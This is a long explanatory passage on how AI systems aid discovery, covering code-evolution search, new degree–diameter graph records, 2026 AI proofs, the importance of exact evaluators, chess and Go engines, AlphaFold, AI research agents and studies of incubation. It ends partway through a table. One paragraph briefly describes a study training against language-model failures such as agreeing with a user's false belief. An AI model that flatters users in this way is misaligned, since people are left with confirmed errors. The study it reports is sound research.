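The second step chooses earlier programs for a mix of quality and variety, as Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) explain in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. If it took only the programs with the highest scores, the whole collection would soon consist of small variations on one early success. One way to keep variety is to sort candidates into niches and save the best in each, even if it scores badly overall.

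The programs can also search for the answer instead of containing it, so the language model may be improving a search method whose output is the discovery. This is how AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. DeBardeleben describes the result as the first improvement on Strassen in that setting in 56 years. However, Gideoni and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve's developers sometimes added their own ideas to the code and that this helped.

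Newer systems leave more of the procedure to the model. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs) studies earlier attempts, plans and runs its own experiments, and proposes new candidates. A database stores every idea tried so far, along with lessons from experiments that never led to a candidate. Simon's description still fits, but most of the heuristics are now unwritten ones inside the language model.

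### More attempts or better proposals

When a system tries two million programs and finds a good one, it may have succeeded because it tried so many or because the language model made good proposals. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods. One has a language model write many separate programs and keeps the best. The other has the model write a batch, shows it a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, and has it write another batch. Neither uses scores to decide which programs to build on.

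With a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second did so on six. The second also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice in its prompts. Much of the success that seemed to come from evolution therefore came from the language model. Random sampling from a language model is very different from blind search, because the model has learned what sensible programs look like and never produces most of the possible strings of characters.

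Long searches still help on some problems. One of the nine is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while the two simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which presents a rival method, objects that the simple methods do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any field Gideoni and colleagues tested, and that they do worse in the three fields the paper itself covers. Even if this is right, it is remarkable that the simple methods come close.

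The hints people give the system make a large difference. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem includes expert hints, such as putting larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with these hints and three times with hardly any. It reached the best published value in all three runs with the hints and in one of the other three.

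Reformulating the problem helped even more. In the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the comparison improved the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimize. All three methods they ran then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Gangloff (2026) makes a related point in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look for a kind of object that the problem statement already names, and he considers the scoring loop easy compared with deciding what to run it on. People had made that decision beforehand, as they had with BACON.

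Blind search gives a sense of how much attempts achieve without good proposals. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) is about codes that protect a quantum computer's data from errors. When its random search tried ten times as many candidates, the total amount of data that the best codes could hold rose by a factor of only 1.7. The language model's total was 704, against 299 for random search. But a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters candidates without a language model, reached 1,037 with 14,000 tries, while the language model used 213,000. The language model's codes were better at resisting errors. The paper cautions that the budgets differed and the genetic algorithm got no feedback on error resistance, so the comparison doesn't settle which method proposes better candidates.

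Extra attempts can also stop reaching new areas. In *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination*, Pal, Sourav and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates hypotheses about materials by linking concepts in a growing network. According to DeBardeleben, the system kept adding concepts throughout runs of as many as 2,000 rounds, but after a few hundred rounds the new concepts took the network no further from its starting point. From then on, it mostly found new connections between distant concepts within the range it had already covered. This may still be useful, since many discoveries join two known ideas. However, the distance is between meanings as a language model represents them, so it can't show whether the later hypotheses were any less likely to be true.

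It may be possible to avoid this by improving the proposer during the search. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) describes a system that trains its language model on the scores of the programs it has written. The paper compares this system with a FunSearch-style search that leaves the model unchanged, on problems such as bin packing and finding a short route through many cities. In most cases, the trained system's lead grew as both sampled more programs.

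More informative feedback might have a similar effect. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), the model has to predict why a change should help, and it then sees how the program did on each test case instead of a single total. The system produced a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls to the model. FunSearch needed two million programs to find one of the building blocks for large cap sets. The tasks were different, so the ratio of about a thousand doesn't measure how much explicit hypotheses help, but results for each test case do give the model more information than a total.

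### Record graphs

The degree–diameter problem has a public record of progress going back decades. It asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a certain number of connections (the degree) and no two points are more than a certain number of steps apart (the diameter). With degree 3 and diameter 2, for example, a point has three neighbours, each of which leads to at most two more, so the network can have at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points. For degree *d* and diameter *m*, this reasoning gives the upper limit

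1 + *d* + *d*(*d* − 1) + … + *d*(*d* − 1)^(*m* − 1).

Networks hardly ever reach the limit, as Comellas (2023) explains in *Sixty Years of the Degree-Diameter Problem*. For degree 5 and diameter 8, the limit is 109,226 points. The largest known network had 17,030 points from 2006 until August 2026, according to the online list *Largest Known (Degree, Diameter)-Graphs*. People using language models then raised the record to 17,602 on 17 August, 17,724 on 7 October and 18,810 on 15 October.

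Much the same happened elsewhere in the table of records, which covers 126 combinations of degree and diameter. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of the combinations. By comparison, *New results on the degree-diameter problem for undirected graphs* (Comellas, 2025) presents fourteen new record graphs found since a survey published in 2013. DeBardeleben cautions that the older records are incomplete and that the timing alone doesn't prove AI caused the increase.

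There were bursts of records before language models existed. *New record graphs in the degree-diameter problem* (Loz and Širáň, 2008) reports that Michael Dinneen and Paul Hafner contributed 48 new values to the table in 1994, after computer searches through networks built from certain algebraic groups. Loz and Širáň then improved many entries by combining another algebraic construction with random computer search. In both cases, mathematicians chose a promising class of networks for computers to search.

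The 2026 records continue this work. The network with 18,810 points consists of two copies of a group with 9,405 elements, and the choice of a few of those elements determines its connections. Four free choices give fewer than 10^16 possible symmetric networks of this kind, while the number of all networks with that many points and five connections at each point has, by a rough calculation, more than 100,000 digits. Nearly all the narrowing of the search comes from algebra that people worked out years ago.

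A few of the searches hardly needed a clever proposer. For degree 6 and diameter 8, the current record of 80,050 points came from an exhaustive search through one type of network on one chosen group. *Largest Known (Degree, Diameter)-Graphs* credits it to Nishant Bhakar, who chose the topics and reviewed the results, while the language model Claude Fable helped with the searches, the code and the analysis. Dharunish Yugeswardeenoo set the previous day's record of 78,825 points, and describes his method as a search, guided by language models, through classical algebraic constructions. The models seem to have made it much easier to write and run the kinds of searches that specialists already knew about. That is enough to set a lot of records, but the page doesn't show that the models found a new kind of construction.

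### The mathematics of 2026

Proofs are harder to search for than networks, because a partial proof has no obvious score. Even so, language models produced a series of proofs in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. The model found an infinite family of better ones, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and had no special machinery for searching through proof strategies. The result owes more to the quality of the model's proposals than to a programmed search, although the model may have tried many ideas while reasoning.

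In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that each solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. The company estimated that the computing needed to find all ten solutions would cost customers about $2,000 (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). That is cheap, but Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. If there were hundreds of failures, the cost per solution is much higher.

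The October release at least came with a figure for how many open problems OpenAI had given the model, about 4,000 according to DeBardeleben. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of results, which is 9% of that number. This isn't a reliable success rate, because a family of results needn't correspond to one of the original problems, and some of the unchecked proofs may be wrong. The rate would also depend on how hard the problems were and how often the model tried each one. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which suggests that many of the results did not require an enormous search.

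The claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem used far more computing. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI announced on 8 September that its agents had described a flow that blows up. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on the related Euler equations. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents on the main problem for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of work for a single agent. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text.

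It is hard to tell how much of this effort was necessary. The agents shared what they found, so they did not make 10,000 separate attempts. Only another run on the same problem with fewer agents would show how much their number mattered. They also had help in the choice of problem. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected this to be the next of the seven to be solved. The agents could build on the years of human work that had brought the problem to that point.

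### Why cheap, exact checking matters

This kind of search works despite bad proposals only if its evaluator can identify them. Suppose a proposer writes a million candidates, ten of which are good, and the evaluator passes every good one but also 1% of the bad ones. About 10,000 bad candidates will pass, so only about one in a thousand of those that pass will be good. Trying ten million candidates would produce ten times as many good ones, but also ten times as many bad ones that pass, so the proportion would stay the same. With an exact evaluator, only good candidates pass, so the only downside of more attempts is the resources they use.

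Picking the highest-scoring candidate magnifies the errors of an unreliable evaluator, because the winner is often the candidate with the luckiest score. Gideoni and colleagues found this when they used search methods to design better ways of using a language model on competition mathematics. The designs looked good on the problems used for selection, but on new problems they all did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

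The search for quantum codes had a similar problem. A code's distance is the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the data undetected. The system used a fast estimate of this distance that was often too high, so for part of the search it rewarded codes for error protection they didn't have. A slower exact calculation exposed the error, according to *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*.

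An evaluator's speed and price matter as well as its accuracy. FunSearch's two million programs cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing, or less than a tenth of a cent each. If an expert had needed an hour to judge each program, the same search would have taken about a thousand working years. Checking the record networks also takes little computation. A computer counts the steps from one point to each of the others, then repeats this from other starting points, and the record-keepers provide scripts that do it. Physical experiments are far slower and more expensive as evaluators.

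Mathematical proofs used to take a lot of work to check too. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an attempt at ten research-level problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. But once a theorem and its proof are translated into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small, well-tested program can check every step. A model did this translation for the Navier–Stokes proof in about 17 hours.

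Lean checks only the translated proof, which may differ from the original. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's proof. In one lemma (a smaller result used on the way to the main one), the Lean version proves a weaker estimate than the written version claims. This doesn't refute the theorem. If the final statement was translated correctly, the weaker estimate was evidently enough to prove it. But the written proof may still contain a mistake at that point, because Lean didn't check the stronger estimate.

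Even if the translation were perfect, the theorem might not answer the question people cared about. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The mathematicians who spoke to NPR in September believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Lean can check that a proof is valid, but nobody has an equally easy and exact test of whether it helps a mathematician understand why fluids blow up.

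## Intuition as recognition of learned patterns

Scientists often have to make judgements they cannot easily check, such as which of ten anomalies to investigate or whether an idea for a proof is worth a month's work. Many rest on intuition, which here means fast judgement whose grounds the person cannot fully state. Peirce attributed good guesses to instinct, but Simon thought they came from experience and wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". An expert sees a familiar pattern and remembers what went with it before, much as people recognize a friend's face without being able to say how.

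If Simon was right, a machine that learns from enough examples can have intuition too.

### Chess positions, real and scrambled

Simon's best-known evidence is about memory for chess positions. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested three players, from a master to a novice. A player saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. In tests like this with positions from real games, masters replace nearly all of about two dozen pieces, good amateurs about half and novices about eight. When the experimenters scrambled the same pieces at random, everyone, including the master, replaced only three or four. So masters remember real positions well because those positions contain patterns they have seen before, not because they have better memories in general.

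Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, and noted which pieces the players placed after each glance. These groups, and the groups placed between long pauses in the memory task, showed which pieces a player stored together as a "chunk". If short-term memory holds about seven items, a player must store three or four pieces as each item to remember two dozen. A common estimate is that a master knows some 50,000 chunks, though critics think this is too high.

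According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, a 1996 analysis by Fernand Gobet and Simon found that experts still have a slight advantage in recalling scrambled positions, apparently because a few small patterns survive the scrambling by chance. Recall also gets worse when a real position is mirror-reversed, which suggests that a chunk is a particular arrangement of pieces on particular squares.

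Chunks help a chess player in two ways, and only the first makes up for a human limit. They pack several pieces into one item, which helps a mind with a small working memory, but a computer stores a scrambled position as easily as a real one. They also bring good moves to mind, which could help any player that can't examine every continuation. The memory experiments don't test this second benefit directly, and masters also calculate ahead, so it is unclear from the experiments how much of a master's strength comes from recognition. In a chess program, researchers can switch off the calculation and measure how well the program plays without it.

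### When to trust an intuition

Recognition can also produce confident mistakes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when experts' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that the environment has to be regular enough for what the expert notices to predict what happens next, and that the expert needs enough practice and feedback to learn those regularities.

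A regular environment can still involve chance. The cards in poker are random, but the odds are stable, so a player can learn them. Feedback can mislead, though. One of their examples is a physician in the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues and often predicted, correctly, that they would develop typhoid. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and his correct predictions were no evidence that he could detect it.

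Neither condition mentions a brain. They apply to any learner whose judgements come from past cases, including a neural network.

### How AlphaGo Zero turns search into recognition

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go without studying human games. Its neural network took a board position as input and produced a probability for each possible move, called the policy, and an estimate of who would win, called the value. The network started with random settings, so its moves were random at first.

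Before each move, the program searched ahead, guided by the network. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a recent chess program of the same kind. At each point in the search, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is how good the move has looked so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *P*(*a*) is the probability that the network gave the move when it first evaluated the position. *N* is the number of times the search has visited the position, *N*(*a*) is the number of times it has tried the move, and *c* is a constant that Braun sets to 1.5.

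Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. The network gave its highest probability, 0.6, to a move that has an average value of 0.10 after 80 tries, so its total is about 0.21. Another move had a probability of only 0.05, but its average over four tries is 0.20, which gives it a total of 0.35. The search therefore tries the second move next. If that move keeps doing well, it will end up with most of the visits despite its low initial probability.

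Training then moves the network's policy towards the share of visits that the search gave each move, and its value towards the result of the finished game. If the neglected move got 70% of the visits, the network learns to give it a probability closer to 70% in similar positions. The next search starts from this better estimate, so more of the search can go towards finding further improvements, which the network then learns as well.

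To measure what AlphaGo Zero's network had learned, DeepMind had it play its preferred move without searching. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is close to the 3,144 of the full AlphaGo program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, so recognition alone was enough for very strong play. But the same network with search would have beaten the version without search practically every time, because a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

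Braun's program shows how the gap grows with the amount of search. He trained a small network for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, then tested it against the chess engine Stockfish.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

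The first hundred searches add slightly more than all the rest combined. Even with 100,000 searches, which take less than five seconds, the program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, so it still depends on the network to guide the search.

### Chess without search

In AlphaGo Zero, the same program did the searching and the learning. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues separated the two in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human chess games. This produced 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network to predict the estimates. The network chooses a move by scoring each legal move and taking the best, without looking at the opponent's replies.

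The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, because nearly every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. But its rating was only 2,299 in a tournament against other programs, where the version of Stockfish used to train it scored 2,711. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because Lichess ratings run higher than ordinary tournament ratings, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

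A later network did slightly better with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, attribute much of this to how their network represents the board. Many networks have an inductive bias toward relating things that are close together, but a bishop may matter most to a square at the far end of its diagonal. In a small model, a representation better suited to chess, which could learn such relations, improved the choice of moves more than making the model twice as large would have.

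These networks may also look ahead to some extent internally. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one chess network represents future moves while choosing the current one. "Recognition" may therefore be too simple a word for what a large network does, even without a separate search program. When their starting network failed a chess puzzle, the winning move was its second choice 71% of the time. A very short search between the top two moves could in principle fix many of these failures, if it could tell which move was better.

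Machines have been able to play superb chess without learned intuition since 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them using largely hand-written rules. Today's Stockfish also searches very fast, but it judges positions with a neural network. Intuition provides a quick estimate of what is worth pursuing, and such an estimate is useful even to a machine that calculates far faster than people do. Learning from examples is one way to provide it.

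### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search additional training can replace. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how much they searched when playing. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training computing let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search computing, until there was no search left to remove.

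Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, because a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. But a program is trained once and searches at every move. Let *T* be the compute used for training and *S* the compute for all the searching the program will ever do. Training ten times as much changes the total from *T* + *S* to 10*T* + *S*/15, which is less if *S* is more than about 9.6 times *T*. So training more uses less compute overall if the program will face the same kind of position very often, and searching more uses less if it won't.

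Hex on a small board has simple rules and an exact result, and Jones tested searches of at most 512 steps, so there is no reason to expect the factor of fifteen to hold in a laboratory. But the reasoning about repeated use still applies there. A chemist who reads thousands of similar spectra benefits from learning to recognize what they show, but a physicist facing a contradiction that has come up only once has few earlier cases to learn from and may have to work through the possibilities.

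### AlphaFold and the structures it learned from

AlphaFold does for proteins roughly what these networks do for chess. A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A chain of 100 amino acids can bend at about 198 main angles. If each angle could take just three values, the chain would have 3^198, or about 10^94, possible shapes. Earlier programs searched for shapes with low energy, using fragments of known proteins and other shortcuts to avoid trying every possible shape.

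DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts where each atom goes from the protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms, rather than searching through shapes in this way. If a positively charged amino acid attracts a negatively charged one elsewhere in the chain, a change in one often comes with a change in the other. Two positions that keep changing together across the related sequences are therefore probably close in the folded protein. The network learned to combine many such clues, and it refines its prediction by feeding its output back in a few times. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error was about the width of an atom, roughly a third of the error of the next-best method.

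No biologist could do this by eye, the way a chess player judges a position, so a network can learn to recognize patterns beyond human intuition. But AlphaFold could not have learned these patterns through self-play. A Go program can determine the winner from the rules, whereas only an experiment can show how a real protein folds. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971, often after months or years of work on a single protein. AlphaFold also learned from some of its own confident predictions, but it needed the measured structures first.

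The archive meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions because the same physics governs every protein and there were plenty of correct answers to learn from. AlphaFold's predictions are usually less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. It estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, which helps biologists decide where they still need an experiment.

### Predicting the results of research

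BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, tests judgement about a broader subject than protein shapes. The task is to pick the real summary of a neuroscience study from two versions, one with the actual result and one with a plausible altered result. The researchers took a language model's answer to be the version with the lower surprisal, meaning the one it assigned a higher probability. The models they tested averaged about 81%, while 171 neuroscientists averaged about 63%.

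The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they were also using the background and methods. The researchers also found no sign that the models had memorized the studies. In later work, the group trained a small model on neuroscience text alone, and it roughly matched the human experts. This fits Simon's account, because a model that small has little general reasoning ability but can learn which methods tend to go with which results.

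However, the task offers only two options, and someone else has already chosen the question and designed the study. It also rewards predicting what neuroscientists publish. If journals prefer clear positive results, a model can score higher by picking them, regardless of what is true of the brain.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a decision closer to those researchers face. In 2025 they asked models which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of tests. A model trained on about 6,000 earlier comparisons and able to look up related papers was right 77% of the time. Some of the best models of the time did no better than chance without this training. On ideas about language processing, the trained model scored 64%, against 49% for human experts. It also scored 64% on unpublished ideas.

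The difference training made suggests that the models had lacked feedback on this kind of question more than general ability. The human experts' score suggests that their intuition about such ideas deserved little trust, even though they worked in the field. But the system only compares ideas that someone has already proposed, and the question it is given includes the tests that define success.

### One model, two very different results

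Two studies from summer 2026 used the language model Claude Opus 4.8 for research with and without such a fixed definition of success.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed too much for its predictions to be reliable. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and time on graphics processors to produce a paper. The original authors reviewed the agent-written papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

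The agents did well on the engineering, and the authors thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small tests that were too weak to show whether the hypotheses were wrong. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents their papers weren't good enough and pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They spent less than half their budget. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems, though it spent its whole budget in about two days.

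The sample is tiny. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare with the AI's. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Still, the papers seem to have been weak for ordinary reasons, such as small, hand-picked datasets and conclusions that went far beyond the data.

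In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems whose solutions a computer could score. Each problem was a way language models misbehave, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or making claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on a problem together for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, received a score and shared their findings. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems.

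The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

But the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers got one attempt without seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck as well. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to pass the best human idea, enough time for at least 27 attempts if they made 150 in at most 48 hours. Their early proposals were apparently worse than the best human ones, so the result is better evidence for the value of many quickly scored attempts than for superior intuition. Chen and colleagues suggest that people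 should choose the tests and refine the methods that the agents find.

The two studies suggest that the model can propose sensible ideas in both settings but makes much better use of a score than of criticism. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent could tell from a low score that a method had failed, and it could try another in the next session. The agents in the other study had no score to help them decide whether a hypothesis was wrong or the test was too weak, or whether to respond to a criticism with another caveat or a new project.

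### Does choosing problems give too little feedback?

A sceptic could say that the most important scientific judgement is which problem to work on, and that nobody can learn this the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback and a predictable task. Feedback on problem choice is neither immediate nor accurate. A scientist might choose fifty substantial problems in a career, whereas Braun's program finished more than three million games in two and a half days. The scientist may also wait years to learn how each problem turned out, and never finds out how the rejected ones would have gone.

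The verdicts that scientists do receive are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, and about half of the variation in scores was subjective.

The shortage is partly a human limit, though. If a yes-or-no verdict on whether a problem was worthwhile is right 60% of the time, it carries about 0.03 bits of information, so it takes at least 34 such verdicts to match one perfectly reliable verdict. A scientist who received fifty of them over a career would get less than two bits. A machine that learned from a million could in principle get about 29,000 bits. Human scientists also learn from other people's successes and failures, but none of them can read a million papers. Wen and colleagues' system is a small example of learning from pooled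 experience.

Delayed feedback alone doesn't prevent a machine from learning. By playing millions of games, AlphaGo Zero learned which early moves in Go were good, even though a game's result comes only at the end, after a couple of hundred moves. Researchers could also train machines on parts of scientific judgement that can be checked sooner. For example, a larger experiment can show whether a small one was too weak to reject a hypothesis, one of the decisions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents got wrong. AI reviewers might provide further feedback. They rejected both weak papers, but they had no good paper to compare, so we don't know whether they can recognize one.

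The calculation about a million verdicts assumes that their errors are independent. If everyone in a field undervalues the same kind of problem, a machine trained on more of their verdicts will learn to undervalue it too, just as the physician learned from experience to trust his fingers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a similar danger in AI safety research, where some tasks are so hard to judge that neither people nor machines may notice a systematic error. Scientists also publish little about the projects they abandoned or never began, which makes the problem worse.

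A model can learn from an accurate score and still get worse at the wider task. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one of their chess networks only on puzzles, its accuracy on puzzles rose from about 94% to 97%, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points. Solving puzzles is part of playing chess, but most positions in a game have no brilliant winning move. A model trained to predict citations or reviewers' scores could likewise improve at prediction while getting worse at choosing problems, and it might take years for anyone to notice.

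## Incubation and the value of setting a problem aside

Scientists who are stuck on a problem often set it aside, and some report that the answer came to them during the break or soon after they went back to work. Psychologists call this incubation.

The most famous account comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, in *L’Invention Mathématique* (1908). Around 1880, he spent two weeks trying to prove that there were no functions of the kind he later called Fuchsian. These functions are like a sine wave, which repeats when its input shifts by a full cycle, but they keep the same value under a much richer family of changes to their input. One night, when black coffee had kept him awake, he felt ideas colliding until pairs of them locked together, and by morning he had found a class of these functions. Later he went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped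 onto a bus in Coutances, it struck him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain of this, went on with his conversation and checked it when he got home.

Poincaré believed he had been working on the problem unconsciously. He compared ideas to atoms with hooks. He thought that conscious work sets some of them moving, that they keep colliding during the break, and that the mathematician's sense of beauty picks out the combinations that deserve attention. In 1926 Graham Wallas divided creative work into four stages: preparation, incubation, illumination (when the answer arrives) and verification. Stokes (2007) credits the same division to Poincaré and another French mathematician, Jacques Hadamard.

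Hadamard added his own memories in a 1945 book, including one of a long-sought solution that came to him as a noise woke him. He also asked mathematicians in America how they worked, with most of his questions about mental images. Albert Einstein replied that he thought in visual and muscular elements and looked for words only afterwards. A survey like this describes how research feels to people who are good at it, but it can't show how often breaks help, because nobody counted the breaks that led to nothing.

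Memories are weak evidence for other reasons too. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, points out that Poincaré was recalling events from nearly thirty years earlier, although he was still doing mathematics and could have described something more recent. Gilhooly also says that several other famous stories have proved false, including the one about August Kekulé discovering the structure of benzene in a dream. Even a perfect memory can't show whether setting the problem aside helped, because Poincaré might have had the same idea a day sooner if he had stayed at his desk.

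### What the experiments found

Experiments can compare people who take a break from a problem with people who work on it continuously. Both groups get the same amount of working time, and the break is usually filled with another task. One problem used is the cheap necklace problem, in which people have to join four chains of three links each into one loop for no more than 15 cents. Opening a link costs two cents and closing one costs three. Most people try to join the chains end to end, which takes four links and costs 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain apart and use its three links to join the others. *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes an experiment in which one group got stuck and then had a four-hour break, while another went back to work after a short questionnaire. According to the same paper, people who take a break from this problem are more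 likely to solve it later.

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that taking a break from a problem improved performance by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who had a break would outscore a random person who didn't about 58% of the time. Breaks helped most with tasks that require many ideas, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, and less with word and picture puzzles that have a single answer. They also helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand. A demanding task during the break reduced the benefit, but on word puzzles an easy task was better than resting.

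Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, also found that breaks help, with an average benefit of 0.39 across 52 studies. In contrast to the earlier analysis, they found that the benefit didn't depend on how demanding the break was.

In 2012 Benjamin Baird and colleagues reported that people thought of better uses for objects only after a break with an easy task, which seemed to let their minds wander. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, list several later experiments that found no such advantage. In their own experiment with 85 people, mind wandering had no significant effect on how many uses people listed or how original they were. People listed more uses after the break, but everyone took a break, so trying a second time might explain the increase.

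The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a bolder claim, known as unconscious thought theory. He argued that the unconscious mind can handle far more information than the conscious one, so people facing a complicated choice should distract themselves instead of thinking it over. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, in *On making the right choice* (2015), tested this on 399 students, who read twelve facts about each of four cars or apartments and then picked the best. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word puzzles. The puzzles gave no advantage, and the earlier positive results had come from small studies. Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, found no significant benefit for medical decisions either. However, *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* reports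 a small benefit in a joint analysis of up to 822 people. If the effect is real, it is probably too small to be much use.

Breaks seem to help a little, mostly with tasks very unlike work on non-Euclidean geometry. The reason they help matters more for an artificial scientist.

### Four explanations

Each of the main explanations depends on a different human limit and makes a different prediction.

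| Explanation | Human limit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious work | Conscious attention can handle very little at once | A break helps even before any work on the problem, especially if it uses a different kind of thinking |
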